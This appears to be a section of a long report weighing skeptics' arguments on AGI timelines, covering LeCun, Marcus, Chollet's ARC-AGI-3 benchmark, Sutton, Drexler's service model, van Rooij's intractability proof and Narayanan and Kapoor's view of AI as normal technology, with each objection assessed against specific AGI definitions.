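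Some skeptics also doubt that scaling can continue. Tim Dettmers, who studies how to run AI efficiently on hardware, predicted in December 2025 that progress would stall by 2027. According to Voss, he pointed out that one generation of NVIDIA chips was three times as fast as the last but used 1.7 times the power. The next was only 2.5 times as fast, again used 1.7 times the power, and needed twice the chip area. Speed per unit of power therefore rose about 1.8-fold, then 1.5-fold. Some of the gain also came from less precise arithmetic, and precision can't be reduced indefinitely.

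These figures are a good reason to expect computing power to grow more slowly, but a weaker reason to expect AI progress to stall. Kaplan credits better algorithms for most of the recent gains, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up without faster growth in training compute.

### LeCun on text and the physical world

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks large language models are a dead end. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta and started a company, AMI Labs, to build "world models" instead. A world model predicts what will happen next in a system's surroundings, including the results of the system's own actions, so the system can compare several actions before taking one.

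At the end of November, 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) (roughly, "Yann LeCun: training AI on text alone can never reach human-level intelligence") reported that LeCun had again made this case in an interview, using a simple calculation. In a version he has used for years, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. The child has therefore received roughly 10^14 bytes of visual data, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. Reading that text would take a person hundreds of thousands of years.

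LeCun's calculation counts bytes, which are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. People who are blind from birth receive far less data and are just as intelligent. His conclusion is also about training on text alone, while the leading models now train on images and sound too.

LeCun made a stronger argument in Seoul in October, based on what machines still can't do. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) (roughly, "'AI godfather' Yann LeCun: the next generation of AI must understand the real world"), he noted that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without training for it, or a "Level 5" car, which could drive itself anywhere a person could. Yet any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice. LeCun thinks language models do well at programming and mathematics because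 these involve predictable sequences, whereas most of the real world is much harder to predict.

The examples are good evidence about physical skill, but predictability doesn't explain the success in mathematics very well. Nobody could predict the steps of a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than a century. It probably matters more that a computer can check a proof, which lets a model practice quickly and an enormous number of times. That explanation still supports LeCun's pessimism about robots trained by present methods, because a robot practices slowly and breaks things.

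LeCun doubts that any intelligence is truly general, so he prefers to discuss human-level AI. His examples suggest he would apply that term to a machine that can handle an unfamiliar physical task, or learn to drive, with about as much practice as a person needs. He disagrees with the AI companies mostly about method rather than timing. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, though he thought it could take much longer.

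### Marcus on unfamiliar cases

Gary Marcus's argument applies to desk work too. He thinks neural networks become unreliable on cases that don't resemble their training data. More data makes such cases rarer but doesn't eliminate them. An ordinary addition program works even on numbers nobody has added before, because it follows an explicit rule. Marcus has therefore long argued for hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

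OpenAI's Astra gave Marcus's view some support in September 2026. When the model played unfamiliar games, it wrote down their mechanics as logical rules and used them to plan. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive and found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product was building symbolic models of a world. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and expected Astra to do best where someone can verify the answer and to have a lot of trouble with open-ended tasks.

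Early tests partly fit that expectation. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes results from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. On the firm's test of factual knowledge, Astra still made up many answers. Its hallucination rate was 51%, a big improvement on the previous model's 92%. Astra also did worse than its predecessor at banking support and at reasoning over long texts.

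Marcus may be right that AI needs symbols, but this is now a weak reason to expect a delay. If a company's ordinary training produces a model that writes its own symbolic rules, the company doesn't have to wait for a separate breakthrough in hybrid AI. According to the description of Marcus's World Science Festival talk, *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, the field is quietly abandoning the "just scale it" hypothesis. If so, companies have changed their methods without any visible pause in progress.

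Marcus has also put money on his view, betting Miles Brundage that AI will not succeed at eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. In September he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. One task is to follow the plot of a new film without making anything up, and another is to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who isn't an expert. Three others are much harder: producing Pulitzer-quality books, Oscar-quality screenplays and Nobel-quality discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. For Brundage to win, AI has to manage at least one of those three, as well as the other seven if it manages only one. Marcus could therefore win even if AI had already replaced most programmers.

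### Mathematics as a test

The strongest form of the claim about training data is that a language model can only recombine what people have already written, and so can't produce an important new result. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, sets a tight limit on how irregularly prime numbers are spread out. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code.

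The code is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. A day later, two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof, stating that they had "full confidence" in it (Faisal, *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof*, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026), mathematicians still lack a complete explanation that a person could read. This gap matters a good deal for what people can learn from the proof, but it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

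This was the most famous of many results. In September OpenAI had disclosed its models' proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. An earlier model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about covering a network with loops so that each link lies on exactly two of them. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted this kind of progress, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

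So the claim that these systems can't produce novel results is wrong. The proofs may recombine known ideas, but so does most human mathematics, and a limit that permits a proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't much use to a forecaster. Marcus's dismissal is only one bad prediction, but it was a confident one about the timing of progress, which is a reason to give less weight to his confidence about other dates.

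The results are weaker evidence that AI can do research alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Alpöge steered the work from an easier setting towards one in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude made an essential suggestion near the end. Looking only at famous successes also hides how often models fail. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Astra was the only model to solve any of a fixed list of 68 open problems in the style of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and that it solved two, at up to $300 an attempt.

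Mathematics also differs from most work in ways that suit present methods. The problem stays the same while the model works on it, and the proof checker Lean can check a proof immediately and with certainty. Success at proving theorems is therefore poor evidence that a model can learn a company's habits over six months, repair a boiler, or make a decision that nobody may ever be able to confirm was right, such as whether to close a factory.

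### Chollet and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher formerly at Google, argues that skill differs from intelligence. A program can excel at a task because it has practiced a huge amount or because its designers built in the solution, but neither helps it with the next task. He therefore measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The ARC Prize foundation follows his view in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, defining AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

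Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and uses small games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, explains that the agent sees a 64×64 grid in 16 colors and a list of permitted actions. The agent must discover by experiment what the objects are, what the rules are and how to win.

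The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people seeing the game for the first time. The scoring squares this ratio. An agent that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1%, according to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*. An agent that needs 20 would get 25%. A perfect score requires finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. One critic complained that the method was designed to produce low scores.

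The scores were low at first. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 attempts and found that the models often understood what a single action did but built a false theory of the game around it. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that solved the cycle double cover conjecture, scored only 7.8%. This supported Chollet's distinction, since the model was highly skilled at mathematics but did poorly at simple, unfamiliar games.

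By early December the results were very different. The table combines standard scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, with adapter scores from ARC Prize's results page.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard software | ARC-AGI-3, developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the standard software, a model carries only its own written notes from one move to the next. OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. When ARC Prize ran the September version of Astra with the adapter and reasoning effort turned off, the model scored 96.7%, compared with 62.7% with the standard software and maximum effort. OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*,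 2026).

Chollet objects to scores that depend on elaborate software around the model, because he argues that the software contains its human designers' intelligence and that a true AGI wouldn't need it. This objection is fair for some systems, such as the one Zeng and colleagues used to reach 99% on the public games with older models. They supplied much of the method by making the models write each game's rules as a program and test the program's predictions. The objection is weaker for OpenAI's adapter, which mostly lets the model remember its own thoughts, as a human player can, and would be just as useful for other long tasks. The standard score is better for comparing models on equal terms, but the adapter score is probably a better guide to what a working agent can do.

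Even a score of 100% doesn't satisfy Chollet's definition, because the test counts only actions inside the game. A model may have practiced on thousands of similar games during training, and outsiders can't check. Under a definition based on efficiency, that practice should count against the model. In January, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that AI reasoning was still limited by the knowledge a model already had. The new scores mean either that this limit has weakened a lot or that companies have extended their models' knowledge to cover this kind of game. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

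Chollet has changed his forecast more than the other critics. In August 2025 he cut his estimated wait for AGI from about ten years to five, which moved his date to around 2030. After Astra's results he said progress had been twice as fast as he expected and moved his date earlier again, according to Pixel Magazine, which gives no year. Readers could easily miss these changes because, as Voss notes, Chollet's 2024 remark that the focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years circulated widely again in October 2026. His current date is closer to the AI companies' forecasts than to the expert panel's 2050.

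### Sutton on learning from experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks language models are limited by what they learn from. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen if it acts. The animal has goals, so it can tell whether things went well, and it keeps learning from the results all its life, while a language model stops learning when its developers release it.

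Reinforcement learning answers part of this argument. A model that writes a program, runs it and gets a reward when it works learns from consequences rather than imitation. But this training happens before release, mostly on tasks the company has prepared. As a result, according to Voss, a model's performance on a task levels off fairly quickly, while people keep adapting throughout a job.

ARC-AGI-3 provides limited evidence against the claim that current models cannot learn from experience, since a model that finishes one of its games has learned the rules by playing and kept them in memory without changing its weights. But the games are short, and the scores don't show whether the same method works for a job that takes months to learn. Disagreement over that question, known as continual learning, underlies many mid-range timelines.

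Sutton would want to see an agent keep improving from its own experience in a world nobody has prepared for it. A system could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still lack this ability, which he considers more important. He sets the bar lower than most people in one respect, because he thinks understanding how a squirrel's mind works would get researchers most of the way to human intelligence.

### Which dates the objections would delay

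If LeCun is right about physical skill, the milestones that include physical work will come late: full automation of labor (FAOL), high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) read literally, and Metaculus's general AI, whose test includes assembling a model car. The Automated Coder (AC) hardly depends on physical skill. LeCun's argument extends to end states limited to desk work only if a lawyer or an accountant relies on the kind of understanding that a child gets from handling objects. Language models' progress at desk work so far makes this doubtful.

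Sutton's objection applies most to AI that could hold a remote job as an employee does. It matters less for the Automated Coder (AC), because an AI company, unlike a small accounting firm, can afford to retrain its models on its own code every few months. Weak judgment would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) more than AC. Results on the few METR tasks that require judgment suggest that models are improving at it from a low base.

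The broadest end states require all the missing abilities. Suppose a forecaster thinks that physical skill, learning on the job and judgment without clear feedback each have a 70% chance of reaching human level by 2035. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them do is 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If a single advance would supply all three, the chance is 70%. The skeptics mostly treat these as separate problems that people must solve one at a time. Forecasters with short timelines expect automated researchers to work on all of them together, so the three abilities would probably arrive at around the same time, if they arrive at all.

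## Arguments that AGI is the wrong thing to forecast

LeCun, Marcus and Sutton mostly disagree with the AI companies about how to build human-level AI. Other critics think AGI is the wrong thing to forecast. Some think "general intelligence" describes nothing real, and others think no machine will ever match the human mind. A third group expects very capable machines but doubts that the arrival of AGI is an event worth dating.

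### Whether anything is generally intelligent

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) makes the clearest recent case against the concept of AGI. It argues that people are specialists in the tasks that kept their ancestors alive, and feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever, is brilliant compared with other people but poor compared with a chess program, and such programs are no longer hard to write.

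Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that this confuses general intelligence with *universal* intelligence, which would mean acting well in every environment a computer could simulate. He claims only that a brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

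Critics of forecasting AGI also cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every problem. Suppose a program has to guess a yes-or-no label for each of ten new objects. There are 1,024 possible sets of labels, and averaged over all of them, every program gets exactly half the labels right. But most of those sets have no pattern, and nobody needs a machine that can learn them. The theorem counts against universal intelligence, which no forecaster is trying to predict, and has little bearing on a machine that does the work people do.

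The writer Kevin Kelly made a related objection in 2017, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions, so nobody can rank minds on a single scale and mark the point where machines pass people. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which a person would struggle to do. In 2021 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned against treating success on a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. She repeated an old comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and thinks it is getting closer to the moon.

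A forecaster can accept all of this, because a forecast needs only a list of tasks. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, AGI has to outperform professionals in a set of occupations, but it could use a different method for each one. The forecast therefore doesn't depend on whether there is such a thing as general intelligence.

The objection weakens some methods more than others. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts every model on a single scale, which is a fair summary if abilities rise together. If they don't, a company could gain 15 points from programming and mathematics alone, and a forecaster who extended the trend would wrongly expect progress in law or management. This is a serious risk, because METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the economy.

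Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to beat people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns something new. This is a harder target than most definitions of AGI, because it includes physical work such as plumbing as well as cognitive work such as tax law. Nobody could grade a forecast of it yet, because they don't say how quickly a system must learn or what makes a task useful. They criticize OpenAI's charter definition because checking it would take an ever-growing set of benchmarks, but checking that a system can learn anything people can do seems to require the same.

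### AGI as a goal and AGI as a forecast

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) makes a more political objection, listing six "traps" that it argues the term makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they share a goal. Another is presenting a choice about values as a technical matter. For instance, defining AGI only by economically valuable work involves a judgment that unpaid care doesn't matter.

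OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI will have achieved AGI only when its systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. This definition is very different from the one in OpenAI's charter. It would also be an odd thing to forecast, since a price war could reduce profits and so delay AGI by this definition without making any model less capable.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to drop AGI as a goal, not just define it better. They concede that some definitions, such as the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues, avoid some of the traps. But they think the word's cultural associations will encourage hype however carefully researchers define it, and they would rather have many specific goals than one.

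The case against aiming for AGI is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out forecasting AGI, since people often need to forecast things that nobody should aim for, such as floods. Forecasters can also follow the advice to be specific, as the AI Futures Project does with its narrower milestones. The warning about hype is harder to address, because newspapers will keep reporting "AGI by 2027" without the forecaster's definition.

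### Many services and no single mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, questioned the usual picture of advanced AI as one mind pursuing its own goals. He proposed thinking of AI as a growing collection of services, a model he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). He defined a service as delivering a bounded result using bounded resources in a bounded time, so translating a contract would qualify but running a company indefinitely would not.

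Drexler argues that AI services could take over each step of AI development, from collecting data to designing, training and testing a model. A collection of services that covered every step could produce new services on demand. The result would be "incremental yet potentially thorough automation of human tasks", according to the abstract of *Reframing superintelligence*. People could also build agents with long-term goals, but progress would not require them. Drexler calls agents "a class of service-providing products" in a sentence quoted in *Comprehensive AI Services*.

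AI development since 2019 has partly departed from this picture. Companies mostly train one large model and adapt it to many jobs, instead of building a separate system for each, and they increasingly sell agents that work for hours by themselves. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, written after GPT-4 appeared, still describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. On this view, a model that answers millions of separate requests supplies millions of services.

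That reply works, but it makes the idea of a bounded service broad enough to include an agent with a month-long project, a budget and a deadline. The distinction then matters more for how people control AI than for when AI will be able to do a given job.

It does affect which definitions of AGI a collection would meet.

| End state | Would a collection of services count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Yes | The test is whether AI can replace the coders within a compute budget |
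| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Yes, if some service chooses research directions well | The test compares the AI with a research staff |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Probably | It gets three months to prepare, which it could use to build missing services |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) | Yes | Both refer to "machines" in the plural or to what is automatable |
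| Transformative AI | Yes | Only the economic effect counts |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Unclear | Panelists would have to decide whether a bundle of products is one system |
| OpenAI's charter | Unclear | Bounded services might not be "highly autonomous" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI | Unclear | One service might not remember what another has learned |
| Amodei's powerful AI | Probably not | Amodei describes one system that can work alone for weeks |
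| Metaculus's general AI | No | A single unified system has to pass every test |

Even if Drexler is entirely right, the forecasts that matter most for jobs would hardly change. Forecasters would still have to decide whether a milestone requires a service to exist or only to be possible, since people may not bother to automate the smallest of the thousands of occupations. If a milestone requires only that somebody *could* build the missing service within a year, as in Grace and colleagues' questions about narrower tasks, it is met once the services that build other services are good enough to do that. That capability is close to automated AI research, on which most short timelines depend.

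### The intractability proof

The most formal argument against AGI comes from cognitive science. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that human thinking is a form of computation, so a machine could do it in principle, but claims to prove that nobody can build such a machine in practice by training it on data. It concludes that any AI people make in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

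They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with ideal working conditions. Ingenia can collect as many error-free examples as necessary, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program of limited size that satisfies:

chance of a human-like response ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviors, |B_s| is the number a person might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) can be small but mustn't shrink too quickly as n grows. If a person might show 5 of 100 possible behaviors in a situation, a program that picks at random succeeds 5% of the time, and Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better.

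van Rooij and colleagues then link this task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The puzzle provides samples from some source of yes-or-no answers, along with a guarantee. Either a small, fast program can predict every answer, or no program of that size can do noticeably better than a coin. The solver has to find out which is true. This sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that it is intractable, meaning that the work becomes unmanageable as the problem grows.

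If Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could use it to solve the puzzle quickly. They would train a program on the samples, test it on new ones and see whether it did better than a coin flip. Since the puzzle has no fast solution, Ingenia can't have a fast method.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues introduce the examples as human behavior, but their proof requires the learning method to work on any source of examples that a computer can sample quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues have therefore shown that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew, but not that human behavior is one of the things no fast method can learn.

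Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behavior with ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. Every step still holds, so the proof would also show that computers can't learn to classify those photographs, though they have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

A repaired proof would need to describe human behavior mathematically and show why no learning method suits it. It might start from some part of human behavior that nobody can learn, but that part could be irrelevant to employers. For example, no program can predict the text a person produces by encrypting messages with a secret random key, but no employer needs one that can. Guerzhoy claims to have shown only that the question is still open, not that human behavior is learnable.

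Language models predict human writing far better than chance, which suggests that human writing isn't among the hopeless cases. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that AI looks human-like only until somebody tests it rigorously, and that it will turn out to make a vast number of errors. That may be true of some systems, but their theorem requires performance only slightly above chance, so frequent errors aren't enough to show that a system falls short.

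The existence of people is also a problem for the intractability argument. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that if no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language, evolution's success on Earth would have been an extremely improbable accident. One could avoid this conclusion by giving up P ≠ NP, the widely held but unproved assumption that some problems have solutions that are much easier to check than to find, but the intractability argument depends on assumptions of that kind.

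This reply doesn't refute the theorem, because evolution didn't learn by sampling human behavior, but it counts against the broader claim that *creating* human-like cognition is intractable. Cotra's evolution anchor estimates that evolution used about 10^41 operations to produce the human brain, which is more than anyone can run but still finite. If the work doubled with every extra bit in a situation's description, a description of only 1,000 bits would take about 10^301 operations.

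Even if the proof were repaired, it would apply only to human-like behavior, while most end states require AI to do good work. A chess program can beat Carlsen without playing like a person, and an AI coder trained by running its programs can improve without imitating any programmer. The proof would most weaken forecasts that rely on a test of imitation, such as Metaculus's two-hour conversation.

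### Whether anyone can model a mind

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go further than van Rooij and colleagues. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2nd ed., 2025), they argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. A computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm carries out a mathematical model. So if nobody can construct an adequate model of the human mind, no computer, however fast, can do what the mind does.

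*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that nobody can adequately model the mind because it is a complex system, meaning one that evolves, depends on its context and has no stable set of possible states. *Complex* is a technical term here, and an airliner would count only as complicated. The paper's main reason is that complex systems are not ergodic. In an ergodic process, a long enough record shows how the process behaves in general. A fair die is ergodic, since 10,000 rolls show the odds for later rolls. A friendship is not, because one remark can change everything that follows, and a model fitted to the past may then be useless.

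Landgrebe and Smith accept that mathematics can model complex systems in part. In an earlier exchange, *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare a machine's imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which partially emulates the real weather.

Landgrebe and Smith's comparison with the weather weakens their case against AGI, because a partial emulation of the weather is good enough to route aircraft. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues more generally that perfect models may be unnecessary and even unhelpful. He adds that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that AGI is impossible in practice with today's mathematics, since they don't prove that nobody will find better theories.

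Their conclusion depends on the assumption that a machine must reproduce the human system to equal it. Most jobs don't require people to reproduce that system. A doctor, for example, uses rough rules and some luck to treat a body that nobody can model completely. To do better than nine in ten doctors, a machine needs better approximations than theirs, but it doesn't need a perfect model of the patient or the doctor.

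Their argument still gives a forecaster a reason to expect slow progress where the past is a poor guide, such as in diplomacy or in running a company through a crisis. People also have patchy records in those jobs. Landgrebe and Smith have other objections, including that machines will never have a will or consciousness. In *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, they say that language models don't know anything and merely compute the most likely sequence of symbols. Someone could accept these objections and still expect TED-AI in 2030, because its definition requires performance but not understanding.

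### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered an objection to forecasting AGI that doesn't depend on any limit to what machines can do. They expect AI to change the economy and society about as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as slowly, with transformative effects "on the timescale of decades".

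"AI as Normal Technology" separates several stages that forecasts often treat as one. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with law firms. A company releases a better language model (invention). Somebody builds a legal research tool on it (innovation) and then has to persuade law firms to use the tool (diffusion). The firms may also have to change how they train junior lawyers and charge clients before they gain much.

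That last kind of change can take the longest. Early factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

Suppose AI can do most legal work by the end of 2027. If it takes two years to build reliable products, eight for most firms to buy them, and then another ten for the firms to reorganize, the profession changes in 2047. If the capability arrives three years late, that date moves to 2050. If it arrives on time but firms buy and reorganize twice as fast, the date moves to 2038. In this example, the much-debated arrival date matters less than the speed of adoption, which few AGI forecasters try to estimate.

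Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AGI is a useful milestone. Their May 2025 essay, "AGI is not a milestone", denies in its subtitle that any capability threshold will lead to sudden effects. In the introduction quoted at *AI as Normal Technology*, they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* questions whether anyone can work out a technology's social effects from the technology alone. It notes that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had predicted had not materialized. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) similarly complain that writers on AGI treat it as a solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

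Critics raise two objections to the argument. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, AI's gradual effects don't show that it resembles earlier technologies, because a technology that starts slowly can still have unusual effects in the end. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* adds that Narayanan's comments seem to allow for AGI, or something very like it, within a few decades. If machines can eventually substitute for people in most work, the word "normal" is misleading, because electricity replaced muscle power but left the thinking to people.

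### Research that needs only one customer

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a company that builds an AI researcher is also its first user. It doesn't have to persuade hospitals or law firms to adopt the product, and its own staff already know how to work with it. Diffusion within one company can therefore take months, even if diffusion across an economy may take decades. If METR is right that AI caused most of the doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress, this kind of internal diffusion has already begun.

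Narayanan and Kapoor argue that faster research speeds up invention but not the later stages. Whether that is true depends on what the research produces. A tool that requires a firm to reorganize will spread slowly, however good it is. An AI that could join a firm as a remote employee, read its files and learn the job from colleagues would require much less reorganization, so it would shorten the later stages. Today's agents can't reliably work this way.

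By October 2026, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the lab's progress had not sped up significantly. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument on a small scale.

Some effects of AI don't depend on wide adoption. A single group could use a very capable model to break into computer systems whether or not businesses had adopted it. A government worried about such attacks should focus on when models will be capable of them, while one planning for unemployment should pay more attention to adoption.

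### What slow economic effects can tell a forecaster

So far AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, although people use it at work more than most forecasters predicted.

These facts are consistent because the expected effect is small. If AI helps with 5.7% of work tasks, as it did at the end of 2025, and saves a quarter of the time on each, it saves about 1.4% of all working time. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's release, that adds roughly half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. Economists would have trouble distinguishing such a gain from its usual year-to-year variation. The gain would be smaller if people spent part of the saved time checking the AI's work.

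The lack of a visible economic effect so far is weak evidence about the next decade, because someone who expects AI to spread over 30 years and someone who expects automated research in 2027 would both have predicted small effects by now. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 was about 0.3% of the American economy. Even if it doubled every year, it would take about five years to reach 10%, and it would look small for most of that time.

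Better evidence would come from occupations in which AI can clearly do the work. If most firms haven't adopted a cheap, reliable system five years after it reaches that point, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about the later stages. "Decades" will seem too long if firms adopt it within a year or two and need fewer people soon afterwards.

### Not on this schedule, not ever, and not a well-formed question

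A forecaster who takes these critics seriously should respond to each differently. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow diffusion is about timing, so it should move probability to later dates in a forecast of economic change, or of any end state that requires people to use the technology. It should hardly affect a date for AC, because an AI company can count as having one before anyone else has access to it.

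Landgrebe and Smith conclude that AGI will not ever arrive, so a forecast can account for their view in the probability it gives to "never". If a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by 2040 and then decides there is a 5% chance that Landgrebe and Smith are right, the new figure is 57% (0.95 × 60%). Van Rooij and colleagues allow that human-level AI is possible in principle, but a machine that takes an astronomical amount of time to build also counts as "never" in any practical forecast.

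Goldfeder and colleagues think the question of when AGI will arrive is badly formed, and so do Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that AGI is a milestone. Their objection is a reason to replace the question rather than to change the probabilities forecasters assign, because a badly formed question has no right answer. A better question would be when AI will be able to do a stated list of jobs at a stated cost. A skeptic who rejects the term AGI may well give an early date for that.

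Surveys tend to mix doubts about whether AGI will be built with doubts about whether people will agree on what counts as AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 20% chance that most of the panel would still not have agreed by 2100 that AGI exists. That figure may include both the chance that the technology arrives after 2100 or never, and the chance that it arrives sooner but panelists are still arguing about the definition. The institute could separate the two by asking panelists what they expect AI to be able to do in 2100 if the panel has not agreed by then.
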